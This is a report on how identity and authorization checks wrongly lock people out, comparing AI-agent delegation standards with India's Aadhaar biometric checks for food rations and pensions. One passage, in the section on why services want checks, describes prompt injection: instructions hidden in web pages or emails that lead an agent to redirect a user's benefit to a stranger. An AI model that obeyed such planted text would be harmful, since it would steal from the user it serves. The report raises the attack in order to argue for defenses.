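# Wrongful lockout by identity and authorization checks in front of AI agents

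## Checks in front of AI agents, and India's ration and pension checks

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that acts for a person by doing things such as filling in forms, booking travel, moving files and paying bills. A growing number of online services require the agent or the person behind it to pass identity and permission checks before the agent can act. Together these checks form a verification layer, which can fail by letting an impostor through or by turning away someone entitled to the service. Work on agents has mostly focused on impostors. The fullest record of people wrongly turned away comes from India, which required poor households to verify their identity with ID numbers and fingerprint scans to get food rations and pensions.

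In an invented example, Ruth is 71 and receives a housing benefit that lapses unless she renews it every year on a government website. Her sight is poor, so she asks the AI agent on her phone to do it. The agent finds the form, fills it in and submits it. The website then texts a six-digit code to the phone number in Ruth's file, to confirm that the request comes from her. She gave up that number two years ago, so neither she nor the agent can get the code, and the renewal period ends on Friday. Her income hasn't changed, and no official doubts that she qualifies.

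### What each check asks of a person

The code that stopped Ruth is one of several checks. Few services use them all, but a full set runs in roughly this order.

The process begins with identity proofing, the one-time step that establishes who a person is. An agency or company compares a passport or driving licence with a selfie, or looks for the person in records it already trusts. Ruth therefore needs a document that spells her name the same way as the records, and often a phone with a decent camera and a face that software can match to an old photograph. Proofing can also be much less demanding. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full design for agent credentials and counts an ordinary email account as one possible basis for a person's identity, alongside stronger digital identities and workplace accounts. An email account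 is easy to get, but it is also easy to lose, and the person then loses everything that depends on it.

Next the service has to know that this agent belongs to Ruth. She signs in and registers the agent with whichever organisation vouches for her identity. South and colleagues suggest that a vendor could register the agent in the background when it creates it. Ruth wouldn't see that step, but she would still have to sign in. Signing in is a form of authentication, the repeated check that the person present is the one on record, and it requires a password she remembers, an inbox she can open or a phone with the right number.

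Then Ruth decides what the agent may do, which is authorization. She usually does this on a consent screen, where she allows or denies the application's request to read her benefit record and submit forms for her. She has to be able to see the screen, read its language, and understand it well enough to refuse the parts she doesn't want. South and colleagues propose that people write the agent's limits in ordinary words. A language model then turns those words into formal access rules, which the person reviews, corrects and approves. This is sensible for security, but reviewing the rules takes more literacy, since they are harder to read than what the person wrote.

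When the agent reaches the benefits website, the site checks that the agent's credentials are genuine, current and meant for this site. Ruth does nothing at this step, but she needs a vendor whose agents the site recognises, and she may not know whether hers is one.

Permission to read a record doesn't include permission to change it, so the site checks again at each action. For a sensitive step, the person may have to approve a prompt on her phone, enter a code sent by text or scan her face again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, describes a method called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication for agents that work for hours unattended. The agent's request for approval goes to the person's own device, and the agent carries on with other work until an answer comes. Ruth's six-digit code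 was a cruder version of this. With either method, she needs a charged phone within reach, on a number the service knows. If the step costs money, she also needs a card or a bank account.

Credentials also expire, and people withdraw them. When a grant runs out and the agent can't renew it alone, Ruth has to sign in again. If she has lost her phone or access to her inbox, she has to go through identity proofing again with whatever documents she still has. To cancel a grant, she has to remember that the agent has access and find the page where she can end it.

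### Who issues the credentials and who checks them

Ruth could avoid much of this by giving the agent her password, as many people do, but the site then can't tell her from the software. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation treats this as impersonation, as opposed to delegation, in which the agent proves both what it is and whom it acts for.

Under South and colleagues' definition of authenticated delegation, a third party must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the human has granted the permissions the agent needs for particular actions. Their design extends two protocols that ordinary applications already use for similar purposes. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one application limited access to data that another holds. In their example, a calendar service reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a statement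 of who the person is, signed by an organisation called the OpenID provider.

Three tokens (small pieces of data that software presents in place of a password) carry the information. The provider signs an ID token that describes Ruth, as it would for an everyday login. An agent-ID token describes the agent, with a unique identifier and perhaps a list of its capabilities and known limits. Ruth herself signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for instance by including a hash of each (a short string that changes if anyone alters the original). The delegation token also specifies what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a service can check for cancellation.

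The benefits website verifies Ruth's signature, confirms with the provider that the ID token and the agent-ID token are valid, and reads the limits before it lets the agent in. If someone tampers with any token, the references stop matching. Signing requires a secret key, which in practice is kept on a device or in an account, so Ruth can delegate only while she has access to that device or account.

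South's later paper describes a variant closer to current practice. The person approves the request, and the resulting access token identifies her and the agent in separate fields. A log can then show who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. Today, an agent's action often looks just like its user's.

Both designs are reliable when one agent does one job for one person, but less so when Ruth's agent hands part of the work to a second agent. The permission should shrink at each handover, and the website at the end of the chain should be able to trace it back to Ruth. In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judged that OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain.

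### Agent standards in late 2026

Much of the infrastructure for agents is built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Its initial design had no authentication, but its *Authorization* (2026) rules, in the revision of 28 July 2026, now specify how an agent gets and uses access. The agent's software contacts a server without a token, and the server refuses the request and directs the software to an authorization server. A browser window opens, the person approves, and the software gets an access token. The software must then include the token in every request. The server must reject expired tokens and tokens meant for a different service.

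If the token is valid but too narrow, the server should respond with a list of the missing permissions, and software acting for a user should request them. Under the rules, servers should list everything the operation needs at once, because requesting permissions one at a time makes the user approve repeatedly. The software can renew a token without prompting the user only if the authorization server has also issued a refresh token, and it must not assume that it will get one. The Agentic AI Foundation presents these clarifications as a response to agents whose long-running tasks need new privileges along the way.

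If a server has announced that it will identify itself in its replies, the software compares that identity, character by character, with the one it recorded earlier, so even a stray slash at the end causes a mismatch. If the mismatched reply is an error message, the software must not display it. This protects against impostor servers, but it would also leave customers of an honest, badly configured server with little explanation.

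What the rules leave out matters more for Ruth. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and the inner workings of the authorization server are outside its scope. So the protocol governs what happens after a person signs in, but each operator decides whether Ruth signs in with a text message, a face scan or a passport, and what she can do if she has none of them.

Agents that operate a web browser, clicking as a person would, bypass this system. South describes Web Bot Auth for these agents, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force under which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent but doesn't establish that Ruth sent the agent.

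China has a national agent-identity system, and in the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the main effort. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In response to a separate NIST request for information, an OpenID Foundation (2026) group attributed the problem to people and agents expecting fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

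In September NIST finalised guidance on protecting tokens from exposure to attackers (NIST, 2026), and in October it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The main project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), is less far along. In November the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, was still inviting comments on the project's page and asking whether a demonstration or some other output would be most useful, although Galluzzo's talk that month already included a planned demonstration. The proposal concerns agents in enterprise settings, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*. A company that issues agents to its own staff knows who the staff are. Ruth has the harder problem of a pensioner's personal assistant arriving at a public website.

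Payment schemes go furthest in recording what a person wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, uses signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records the instruction, such as buying a train ticket under a certain price. A cart mandate records approval of the specific purchase, and the agent may generate one itself when the purchase exactly meets the conditions the person set earlier. KYAPay, also described in South's paper, is for an agent that arrives at a service where its user has no account, and it combines verified identity claims and payment details in a single token. Visa and Mastercard announced their own agent programmes in 2025. All of these schemes assume that the person has a means of payment, and usually that they have passed the identity checks needed to get one.

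### Why services want the checks

The security case for checking agents is strong, and most of it predates AI. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes the habits that worry its security engineers. When people share passwords with agents, nobody can establish afterwards who made a transaction, which matters a great deal for bank transfers and health records. Long-lived access keys work for anyone who gets hold of them, and developers leave them in configuration files and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them.

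An attacker can hijack an agent without stealing anything, by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the agent follows as if they came from its user. South and colleagues argue that because of these attacks, called prompt injections, limits on agents have to sit in ordinary access controls, outside the language model. If Ruth's agent has her full login, a planted instruction could make it redirect her benefit to a stranger's account, but if it may only submit the renewal form, the same instruction gets the attacker very little.

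When a customer denies ordering something an AI agent bought, the customer may be lying, the agent may have misread an instruction, or the customer may have lost control of the agent. Without a signed record, the shop can't tell which, and somebody has to absorb the loss.

Checks can also prevent wrongful refusals. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent sending a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. If the agents can't authenticate each other, a fraudster can pose as the hospital, and the insurer's agent may also reject valid claims because it can't confirm that they came from the hospital.

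More checks don't always improve security. South and NIST both warn of consent fatigue, in which people who get many approval requests start tapping "allow" without reading them. NIST's post adds that consumers will go back to sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Revocation is weak as well. South calls it largely unsolved where agents have passed permissions on to other agents, and suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, which limits the damage if it is cancelled late.

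Nobody knows how often these checks stop somebody like Ruth. India's ration and pension checks follow much the same steps and have run for years on hundreds of millions of people.

### The same steps in an Indian ration shop

India's Public Distribution System provides monthly grain rations through licensed shops. Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, most eligible households can claim five kilograms per person, and the poorest can claim 35 kilograms per household. The grain cost a few rupees a kilogram until 2023, when the central government made it free.

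A household goes through proofing twice. State officials decide whether it qualifies and issue a ration card that lists its members. Separately, each member enrols for Aadhaar, the 12-digit national identity number. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the system, records ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph, and compares them with existing records so that nobody gets two numbers. Applicants normally bring proof of identity and address, but a person without papers can enrol through an approved introducer or the head of the family.

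Binding is done by seeding, in which someone enters each member's Aadhaar number against the matching name in the ration database. A different office built that database, often from paper forms and with its own spellings. Cardholders can't reliably tell from the card whether the entry exists or is correct.

Anyone on the ration card whose number is in the database can usually collect the whole household's grain. A neighbour can't, although some states let an infirm cardholder nominate someone outside the household.

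At the shop, the dealer types the ration card number into a point-of-sale machine and selects the household member who has come. The member presses a finger to the scanner, and the machine sends the print and her Aadhaar number to the authority's central database, typically over the mobile network. The database compares the print with her record alone and returns a yes or a no. On a yes, the machine displays the month's entitlement, the dealer weighs out the grain and the machine logs the sale. This process requires a readable fingerprint, a correct database entry, electricity, a signal, a working machine and a customer with time to make the trip. If the print fails, the fallback may be an iris scan, a one-time code sent to the phone number in the Aadhaar record, or an entry in a paper register. Which of these is available depends on the state and, in practice, often on the dealer.

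A successful identity check at a ration shop proves that a household member came, but not how much grain she received, since a dealer can log 25 kilograms and hand over 22.

The monthly reconciliation of stock is a check on the dealer. States used to send each shop its full allotment every month, whatever it had sold. With electronic records, officials can work out how much stock a shop should have left and subtract it from the next shipment. If a shop has an allotment of 5,000 kilograms and the machine logs sales of 4,200, the state treats the other 800 as stock in hand and ships 4,200 next time. If the dealer diverted the 800 kilograms to the open market, the shop is now short, and either the dealer makes up the gap or the customers go without. A randomised experiment in the eastern state of Jharkhand measured the effects of the fingerprint check and then of reconciliation.

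Officials also periodically call cardholders back to re-verify themselves against Aadhaar, and they cancel cards they judge to be duplicate, ineligible or unused.

Pensions follow the same pattern, with a bank in place of the ration shop. India's social pensions pay small monthly sums to poor people who are old, widowed or disabled. An applicant takes proof of age and circumstances to a local office, where staff add the applicant's Aadhaar number to the pension list. The bank links the same number to the applicant's account. When the state pays through the Aadhaar Payment Bridge, the money goes to whichever account was most recently linked to that number. That may be an account the pensioner has forgotten or didn't know was linked.

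She can collect cash at a bank branch or from a banking correspondent, a local agent of the bank who checks her fingerprint on a small portable machine before paying her. Her pension also depends on a recurring check that she is still alive. Retired government employees can file a yearly digital life certificate with a fingerprint, iris scan or face scan. For social pensions, local officials verify the lists, in some places by visiting pensioners and in others by asking them to come in, and payment stops for anyone the officials record as dead.

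## What counts as an exclusion error

An exclusion error happens when a person who is entitled to a service and wants it doesn't get it because of how the system checks or records people. A household survey can establish whether a family is entitled to grain, wants it and got any. Showing that the system was the cause is harder, because many Indian families went without their grain long before fingerprint checks began.

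### The rate, and the part due to the check

The basic rate is

P(no service | entitled and wants it)

which reads as the probability that a person goes without, given that she is entitled to the service and wants it. It takes in every reason for going without, including a dealer who sells her rice to someone else. To find the part due to the check, subtract the same rate without the check:

P(no service | entitled and wants it, check in force) − P(no service | entitled and wants it, no check)

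Suppose 1,000 entitled households want this month's grain. Under paper ration cards, 150 of them get none, and under fingerprint checks, 174 get none. The exclusion rate with fingerprint checks is 17.4%, and the checks account for 2.4 percentage points of it.

Those figures are close to real ones. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes an experiment with the government of Jharkhand, which introduced fingerprint machines early in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts and later in 45 others. In the 45 that still used paper, about 15% of households got nothing in a given month. The share was 2.4 percentage points higher where the machines had arrived, a difference statistically significant only at the 10% level. So most of the households that got nothing after the check was introduced would probably have got nothing without it.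 The extra 2.4 points still came to nearly 300,000 people.

The subtraction gives a net figure, so a check that harmed many people could still show an effect of zero. Among the 1,000 households, 24 might have lost their grain, or 40 might have lost it while 16 others gained it because the dealer could no longer draw rations in their names. The trial can't distinguish these cases, and Muralidharan and colleagues note that it doesn't identify which households the check shut out.

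The answer also depends on what "no check" means, since each comparison would give a different number. In Jharkhand it meant paper ledgers that dealers kept and officials rarely audited. For Ruth, the pensioner whose agent couldn't renew her housing benefit, it might mean a website that accepts any form with her name on it, or a clerk who knows her.

### Failure, burden, deterrence and denial

People use "exclusion" to mean different things. The Center for Global Development's *Does Digital ID Improve Governance?* reports difficulty telling whether, in its own surveys, the word meant inconvenience, a late benefit or no benefit at all.

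Denial and deterrence are exclusion errors if the check or the record causes them. Denial is when the service refuses a person and she ends up without it. Deterrence is when a person stops trying because she expects to fail or can't manage the burden, which is what she must do or spend to get through. A failure is an attempt that doesn't go through. Failures and burdens are exclusion errors only if they lead to denial or deterrence.

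A false non-match occurs when the scanner wrongly rejects a genuine finger. A failed transaction is any trip to the shop that ends without a sale, whether because the server was down or because the dealer had gone home. Neither measures how many people went hungry. Jharkhand's machines allowed three tries and then offered a code by text message, so a woman whose thumb was wrongly rejected could still get her rice if her index finger worked. In *Aadhaar authentication failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, biometric mismatch accounts for about 92% of failed authentications, with invalid numbers and missing biometric data among the other causes. But mismatches can also come from impostors, whom the check is right to reject.

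A woman who gets her grain on the third trip has had two failed transactions and the burden of extra trips, but not an exclusion error. She is close to one, though, because Jharkhand's machines let a household collect only the current month's grain and any balance from the month before. A family that had not collected its January rice by the end of February lost it for good.

In the Jharkhand trial, the check doubled unsuccessful trips from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month and added 7 rupees to the 41 that an average household spent on collecting its benefits. These averages sound small, but the burden can be heavy. *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026), a report for the Australia India Institute, describes it based on years of fieldwork in rural Rajasthan. Day labourers lose wages while they wait for a connection. Someone whose fingerprint fails three times may have to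 wait several hours, or until the next day, to try again. The text-message code requires a phone, a paid-up number and a trip to an enrolment centre whenever the number changes, and in a family with one handset, the main earner has usually taken it to work. Correcting a misspelt name can mean visits to several offices, with a rejection at each.

Some families send a child because the child's fingerprints are less worn. Mudliar obtained authentication records through a right-to-information request and found that children from households below the poverty line made up a disproportionate share of the scans. The scans alone don't prove that a child missed school, and fieldwork of this kind can't show how common any of these burdens are. But the exclusion rate still counts a family as a success when a nine-year-old spends the morning at the ration shop and comes home with wheat.

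### People who stop trying

The machine logs only attempts, so a person who gives up no longer appears in its records. The exclusion error rate should still include her as long as she wants the grain.

Indian officials now treat an unused ration card as a sign that the household doesn't want the grain or isn't entitled to it. SCC Online's *Mandatory e-KYC for Ration cards every 5 Years* (2025) sets out a July 2025 rule under which states temporarily disable any ration card that nobody has used for six months, then verify the household in person and against Aadhaar within three months. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October* (2026) reported the first national round. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026) gives the reasoning that some people got a card mainly to qualify for other schemes,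 such as public health insurance, and never buy the grain.

Some of the people who don't collect grain surely don't need it, particularly in Kerala, which is much richer than Jharkhand. But when Muralidharan and colleagues asked the Jharkhand households that never collected why they didn't, only 1% said they hadn't tried because they didn't need it. The rest had tried, or had stopped because they didn't think they would succeed. Sales records don't show how many of the 15.8 million don't want grain and how many gave up on getting it, and a rule that disables unused cards treats both groups the same until somebody visits.

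### Neighbours, phone lines and empty shops

Under paper ration cards in Jharkhand, it was not uncommon for a neighbour to collect the ration of an old man who couldn't walk to the shop. If the neighbour still gets the grain after fingerprint scanners are introduced, the man isn't excluded, whatever the rules say about who may collect. He is excluded if the scanner rejects the neighbour and nobody else can go. A count of false non-matches would miss this case, because the scanner correctly rejected the neighbour and never scanned the man's finger.

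The record can also show a sale when the customer got nothing. A Business Standard columnist met a woman whose shop had refused her January ration, although the online data showed that she had authenticated and received five kilos on the 20th. Two neighbours told similar stories. The dealer may have told them their fingerprints had failed and kept the grain. Down To Earth's *Many go without ration, pension in villages* describes a dealer who linked one woman's biometric data to the Aadhaar number of another woman with the same first name, who was entitled to 25 kilos of wheat a month rather than five. For two months the first woman got the second woman's wheat, so each transaction was both an inclusion error and an exclusion error.

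Suppose the website refuses Ruth's agent, but the benefits office also has a phone line. If she calls and renews, the refusal only meant she had to make a phone call. If she doesn't call and the benefit lapses on Friday, the refusal is an exclusion error, because she would have kept the benefit without the check. Whether the phone line was a usable alternative depends on whether she knew about it, whether anyone was answering calls before Friday, and whether that person could do the renewal. These facts are worth recording, but they don't change the outcome.

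The same objection has come up in India. According to Frontline's *Regime of rejection*, the head of the authority that runs Aadhaar argued that a failed authentication doesn't count as exclusion, because the law obliges agencies to provide for exceptions. According to a minister's written reply to parliament, Lok Sabha's *Aadhaar Seeding in Ration Cards* (2023), the central government has repeatedly advised states that no genuine household should lose its grain merely because it has no Aadhaar number or because authentication failed. An exception helps only if the dealer applies it, and Jharkhand's rollout had no effective manual override.

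A household that goes home with nothing because the shop has no stock counts in the basic rate, but not in the part due to the check if the shop would have been empty anyway. This distinction matters a lot for the totals, since in the survey that the Center for Global Development researchers discussed, about three times as many people had gone without rations for other reasons, such as stock-outs, as for reasons to do with Aadhaar. But if the monthly reconciliation of stock left the shop short, the recording system caused the shortage, and the household does count in the part due to the check.

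### Never on the list

Some people are legally entitled to a service but have never been on the list of recipients. In 2015 Parvati Devi, a domestic worker in Jharkhand, asked for a ration card at the local shop and at the district office. Officials told her to apply on the internet, but the man who ran the local internet service couldn't find her name. She gave up for almost two years because each attempt cost her a day's pay. The Caravan's *Despite the constitution of a panel to probe deaths, Jharkhand’s hunger crisis* (2018) describes her case.

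A family's absence from the official list counts as an exclusion error by the identity check if its application failed because of a missing Aadhaar number or a name that didn't match. If the state had filled its quota, or an official misjudged the family's income, the fault lies in how beneficiaries were chosen and would exist without any identity check. The two are hard to separate in practice, and studies that sample from the official list, as the Jharkhand trial did, miss both kinds of case.

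Wrongful deletions are also easy to miss because states may give a deleted household's place to a new one, up to a fixed ceiling. The total number of people on the rolls can therefore stay the same when an entitled family loses its place.

### The deaths in Jharkhand

Eleven-year-old Santoshi Kumari died on 28 September 2017 in Karimati, a village in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Her mother, Koyli Devi, said the girl had kept asking for rice and that there was none in the house.

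Much of the case is undisputed. The district's top official confirmed to The Indian Express that the family's grain stopped in February because its ration card wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Koyli Devi said she had been to the shop, about five kilometres away, seven or eight months earlier, and the people there told her the family's names weren't on the list. "We did not go there again," she said. The state deleted the card on 22 July, according to Rajya Sabha's *Linking of Aadhaar with Ration Cards* (2017), another written reply to parliament. After the outcry, the state suspended the dealer and a supply officer and issued a new card. In *Jharkhand minister admits Simdega girl’s death ‘a big failure of the government’* (2017), the state's food minister told Newslaundry that the family had been refused its ration.

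*No one can be denied rations for lack of Aadhaar* (2017) reported that the head of the Aadhaar authority replied that Aadhaar was not to blame, since the family had held its numbers since 2013. But the numbers were not linked to the family's ration card, and the requirement to link them is part of the check, so this was an exclusion error. It was also a case of deterrence, since the family stopped going to the shop and never complained.

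Accounts differ on whether it killed her. District officials said she died of malaria. A medical practitioner told The Indian Express that he had tested her with a kit two days before her death, found malaria and treated her, and that she felt better the next day. Several villagers agreed that it was malaria, and a member of a local self-help group said the group would have helped had it known the family was short of food. Koyli Devi denied that her daughter was ill or that anyone had come to treat her. Her elder daughter said the family had last bought rice about six weeks before.

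A person who dies with malaria may still have died because of hunger, though both sides argued as if malaria ruled that out. The JSA Hunger Watch Group's *Guidelines for Investigating Suspected Starvation Deaths*, which Indian health activists began work on in 2003, separate the immediate cause of a death from the underlying cause. Malnourished people usually die of an infection. If a well-fed child would have survived the same infection, starvation is the underlying cause. A positive malaria test can't establish whether that was the case.

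To decide whether someone died of starvation, the JSA Hunger Watch Group recommends interviewing whoever nursed them about their symptoms and what they ate in the weeks before. Three doctors then judge the cause separately. Starvation is rated the "most probable" underlying cause if all three name it, "probable" if two do, and "possible" if one does. For adults, the guidelines treat a sustained intake below about 850 kilocalories a day as starvation. For a child, investigators would also look for recent weight records and measure the child's siblings. The group warns against diagnosing a starvation death from one household's story alone, so investigators should also compare local death rates with the state's.

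Even a firm finding of starvation wouldn't show that the refusal caused it. Investigators would also have to know what the family could have eaten with its ration and what else it had to live on. In Santoshi's case, the family certainly lost its ration and hunger plausibly weakened her, but the published testimony doesn't prove that she would have lived with it.

Campaigners have assembled longer lists. Reetika Khera and Siraj Dutta compiled the best known one, which appeared in Khabar Lahariya's *Hunger Deaths in 2015-18*. It has 56 deaths, 42 of them in 2017 and 2018. They judged 18 of those 42 to be directly due to Aadhaar and 7 possibly related to it. They defined a hunger death as one that followed prolonged hunger, with no food or money in the house, where the person would quite likely have lived otherwise. That is the right test, but they applied it to press reports found through Google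 searches. Such reports miss any death that no reporter heard about, and they often rest on a family's word against an official's.

People also described the deaths less precisely as they repeated the numbers. In November 2018 The Wire's *Two More Aadhaar Related Starvation Deaths in Jharkhand* reported food activists' count of 17 starvation deaths in the state since 2017. Panigrahi's later essay *#MarginalizedAadhaar* attributed all 17 to a failure to link ration cards with Aadhaar. But the family of Parvati Devi's husband, Baidyanath Ravidas, who they say starved in late 2017, had no ration card to link until two days before he died.

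India's government told parliament in 2023 that no state had reported a starvation death. In Jharkhand, state inquiries had blamed illness or old age for each alleged case, including that of Ruplal Marandi, a 75-year-old whose daughter said the family had gone two months without grain because her fingerprint wouldn't scan. But the state didn't set up a panel to write a protocol for such cases until early 2018, after it had rejected several of these claims, and The Caravan found that the panel had met once by late April. Because the inquiries had no agreed method, the official count of zero is weak evidence that no one starved.

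The randomised trial found no significant change in average food security, but it surveyed fewer than 4,000 households and asked about diet. It would not have detected a rise in deaths among the few households that lost everything, because those deaths would be far too rare.

### Severity, duration and alternatives

In the exclusion rate, Santoshi's family and a salaried family that missed a month's rice each count as one exclusion. Distinguishing the two cases requires three more facts.

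Severity is how much the loss matters to the person. The average household's entitlement in the Jharkhand trial was worth 595 rupees a month. Koyli Devi's family made 40 to 50 rupees a day selling wood from the forest, so an entitlement of that size equaled about two weeks of their earnings from wood.

A monthly exclusion rate doesn't show how long each household goes without rations. If 2.4% of households get nothing each month, the same 2.4% could be excluded all year, or nearly 29% could each have missed one month. Missing one month is easier to endure, because most families can borrow rice from a neighbour for a few weeks.

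A person's alternatives are other ways to pass the check or other sources of food. People often lose these together. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes a woman named Oram, whose fingerprints the machine stopped recognising. For the last 16 months of her life she got neither her food ration nor her pension, so she also lost money she might have used to buy food. The ration office and the pension office would each count her as one person in their monthly figures. Anyone keeping such a count also needs to record how long each person has gone without, what else they have lost and which other routes they have tried.

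## People who fail the check itself

Sukra Oram had enrolled in Aadhaar, but she spent the last 16 months of her life without her grain or her pension. She was 83, and age had bent her fingers so far that she couldn't press them flat on the scanner. She told The Wire that she had tried to enrol again and found it very hard.

At enrolment, a scanner records the pattern of ridges on a finger. At the shop, another scanner records it again, and software scores how alike the two patterns are. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. No finger gives exactly the same print twice, so the threshold has to allow for some difference. Raising it produces more false non-matches, in which the software rejects a genuine finger, and lowering it lets in more impostors. Anything that lowers the score of a genuine finger makes its owner more likely to be refused.

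Farm work and old age wear down fingerprint ridges, which can make a fingerprint check fail. Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in Jharkhand, tried several times at his ration shop and went home with nothing. The shopkeeper, Manoj Bopai, said he saw several such failures every month, especially among the village's old people. He rubs sanitiser on their fingers and tries each one in turn. An official at the Aadhaar authority's regional office agreed that age, field work and carrying loads can erase fingerprints, and advised people to update their biometrics every five or ten years. An update costs 100 rupees, or 700 if staff bring the machine to the person's home. It should help someone whose prints have changed, but not someone whose fingers have worn smooth.

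Iris scans can fail too. Devaki Bai, who is 80 and lives alone in Delhi, found in 2022 that her fingerprints no longer matched. Delhi's ration shops also have iris scanners, but she had undergone cataract surgery, and her eyes no longer matched either. She went without rations for most of 2023, until an activist filed a right-to-information request and got someone else added to her card to collect them for her.

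Members of parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised the same two problems in July 2025, saying that labourers' worn fingerprints and old people's changed irises no longer matched the records, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. Officials from the authority acknowledged the difficulty and said that upgrades were under way. But the authority doesn't publish failures by age or tell people why it rejected them, and outsiders can't test its matching software because it treats the software as proprietary. The evidence that old people and manual workers fail more often is therefore limited to testimony, official admissions and what is known about skin. They very probably do, but nobody outside the authority can say how much more often.

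Some people have no fingerprints to scan. Ganpat Ramchandra Shrimangale, a 70-year-old from Helamb, a village in Maharashtra's Latur district, lost all his fingers to leprosy. In July 2026 the Marathi newspaper Deshonnati reported that his pension for the destitute had been stopped for three years because he couldn't complete the Aadhaar verification without fingers, and that he was struggling to find two meals a day. A 2026 farm-loan relief scheme in Latur has a special procedure for farmers whose fingerprints can't be recorded (Gajbhiye, *Latur*), so officials there clearly know about the problem.

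### Why three tries may not be enough

The usual remedy for a failed scan is another scan. How much that helps depends on whether failures happen at random or keep happening to the same people. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

Suppose every person fails 2.78% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the last. The chance of failing three times in a row is

0.0278³ ≈ 0.00002

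or about 0.002%. In a population of a million, the check would refuse 21 people.

Now suppose that 2% of people have badly worn fingers and fail 90% of attempts, while the other 98% fail only 1%. The average failure rate is the same as before:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0278

But the share of people who fail three times in a row is now

0.02 × 0.90³ + 0.98 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0146

or about 1.46%. That is roughly 14,600 people in a million, nearly 700 times as many, and all but one of them have worn fingers.

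| Tries allowed | Refused if everyone fails 2.78% of attempts | Refused if 2% of people fail 90% and the rest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78% | 2.78% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 1.63% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 1.46% |
| 10 | practically none | 0.70% |

Retries quickly let through the people who failed by chance. After that, almost everyone left is someone for whom the scanner rarely works, and each further try lets through only a tenth of them.

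The same people come back the next month. If their fingers don't change and they have no other way to pass, people in the worn-finger group lose their grain in 73 months out of 100, or nearly nine months a year. If failures were pure luck, the average person would lose a month's grain about once in 3,900 years. An official who knows only that 2.78% of scans fail can't tell whether the failures are luck or cluster in the same people. The official could find out by measuring how many people who fail once also fail their second try. That share would be 2.78% if failures are luck and about 59% if they cluster as in the example.

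Some failures come down to luck, such as a sweaty thumb or a dropped connection, and a second try usually fixes them. Trying a different finger can help someone with a cut thumb, though field work tends to wear down the prints on the whole hand. But Bopai was already trying every finger, and Hembrom and Oram failed repeatedly, so retries were close to useless for them. Extra tries also weaken security, since an impostor gets them too. Three tries roughly triple a stranger's small chance of a false match.

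### Lost numbers and weak signals

Requesting another one-time code doesn't help if the phone number it goes to no longer works. Codes are supposed to be a fallback for people whose fingerprints don't work, but neither Hembrom nor Oram owned a mobile phone. In rural India, the old people most likely to have worn fingers are also among the least likely to own a phone, so both checks tend to fail for the same person.

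People who own the right phone can still be locked out. The Hindi news site Pratahkal reported in September 2026 that old, widowed, disabled and destitute people around Shirpur, in Maharashtra, were having trouble getting their benefits because of faults in the online system and its codes. A federation of village heads petitioned the local revenue officer to fix the problem.

Weak connectivity is concentrated in particular places, so everyone in a village with no signal fails the check together, even people with perfect fingerprints. These failures look random in national statistics. A person can often pass by coming back the next day, if she can afford to lose another day's wage.

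### The face check for take-home rations

Some of the most recent evidence comes from a different food programme, India's take-home ration. Nearly 1.4 million anganwadi centres, village centres for nutrition and childcare, give packets of food to pregnant women, nursing mothers, adolescent girls and young children. Since July 2025 the central government has required a face check before a centre's worker hands over the food.

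The check has two parts. First, the worker registers the woman once in a government phone app called the Poshan Tracker, using her Aadhaar details. A code goes to the mobile number on her Aadhaar record, and the app compares her photograph with the data held there. The Week's *OTP face recognition for take-home ration to be rolled out across UP* (2025) describes this process in Uttar Pradesh. Then, every month, the worker photographs her again, and the app compares the new picture with the stored one, whether or not the phone is online. Aadhaar records for children under five hold no biometrics, so the worker scans a young child's parent or guardian instead, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*.

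Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 anganwadi workers in three states, along with women who had lost their rations, for *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, an investigation for the Indian news site BOOM. Preeti, nine months pregnant and anaemic, had received no rations for four months because her face didn't match an Aadhaar photograph from before her marriage. She travelled four kilometres to the block office twice to update it, and both times the staff told her the server was down. She expected her face to change again after the birth. A gynaecologist confirmed that pregnancy can alter pigmentation, weight and hair, and that the changes tend to be greater in malnourished women.

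Renu's photograph was eight years old, and her codes went to a phone that her husband had with him in Delhi, where he worked on a building site. The centre removed Renu, 26, from its list ten weeks after she gave birth.

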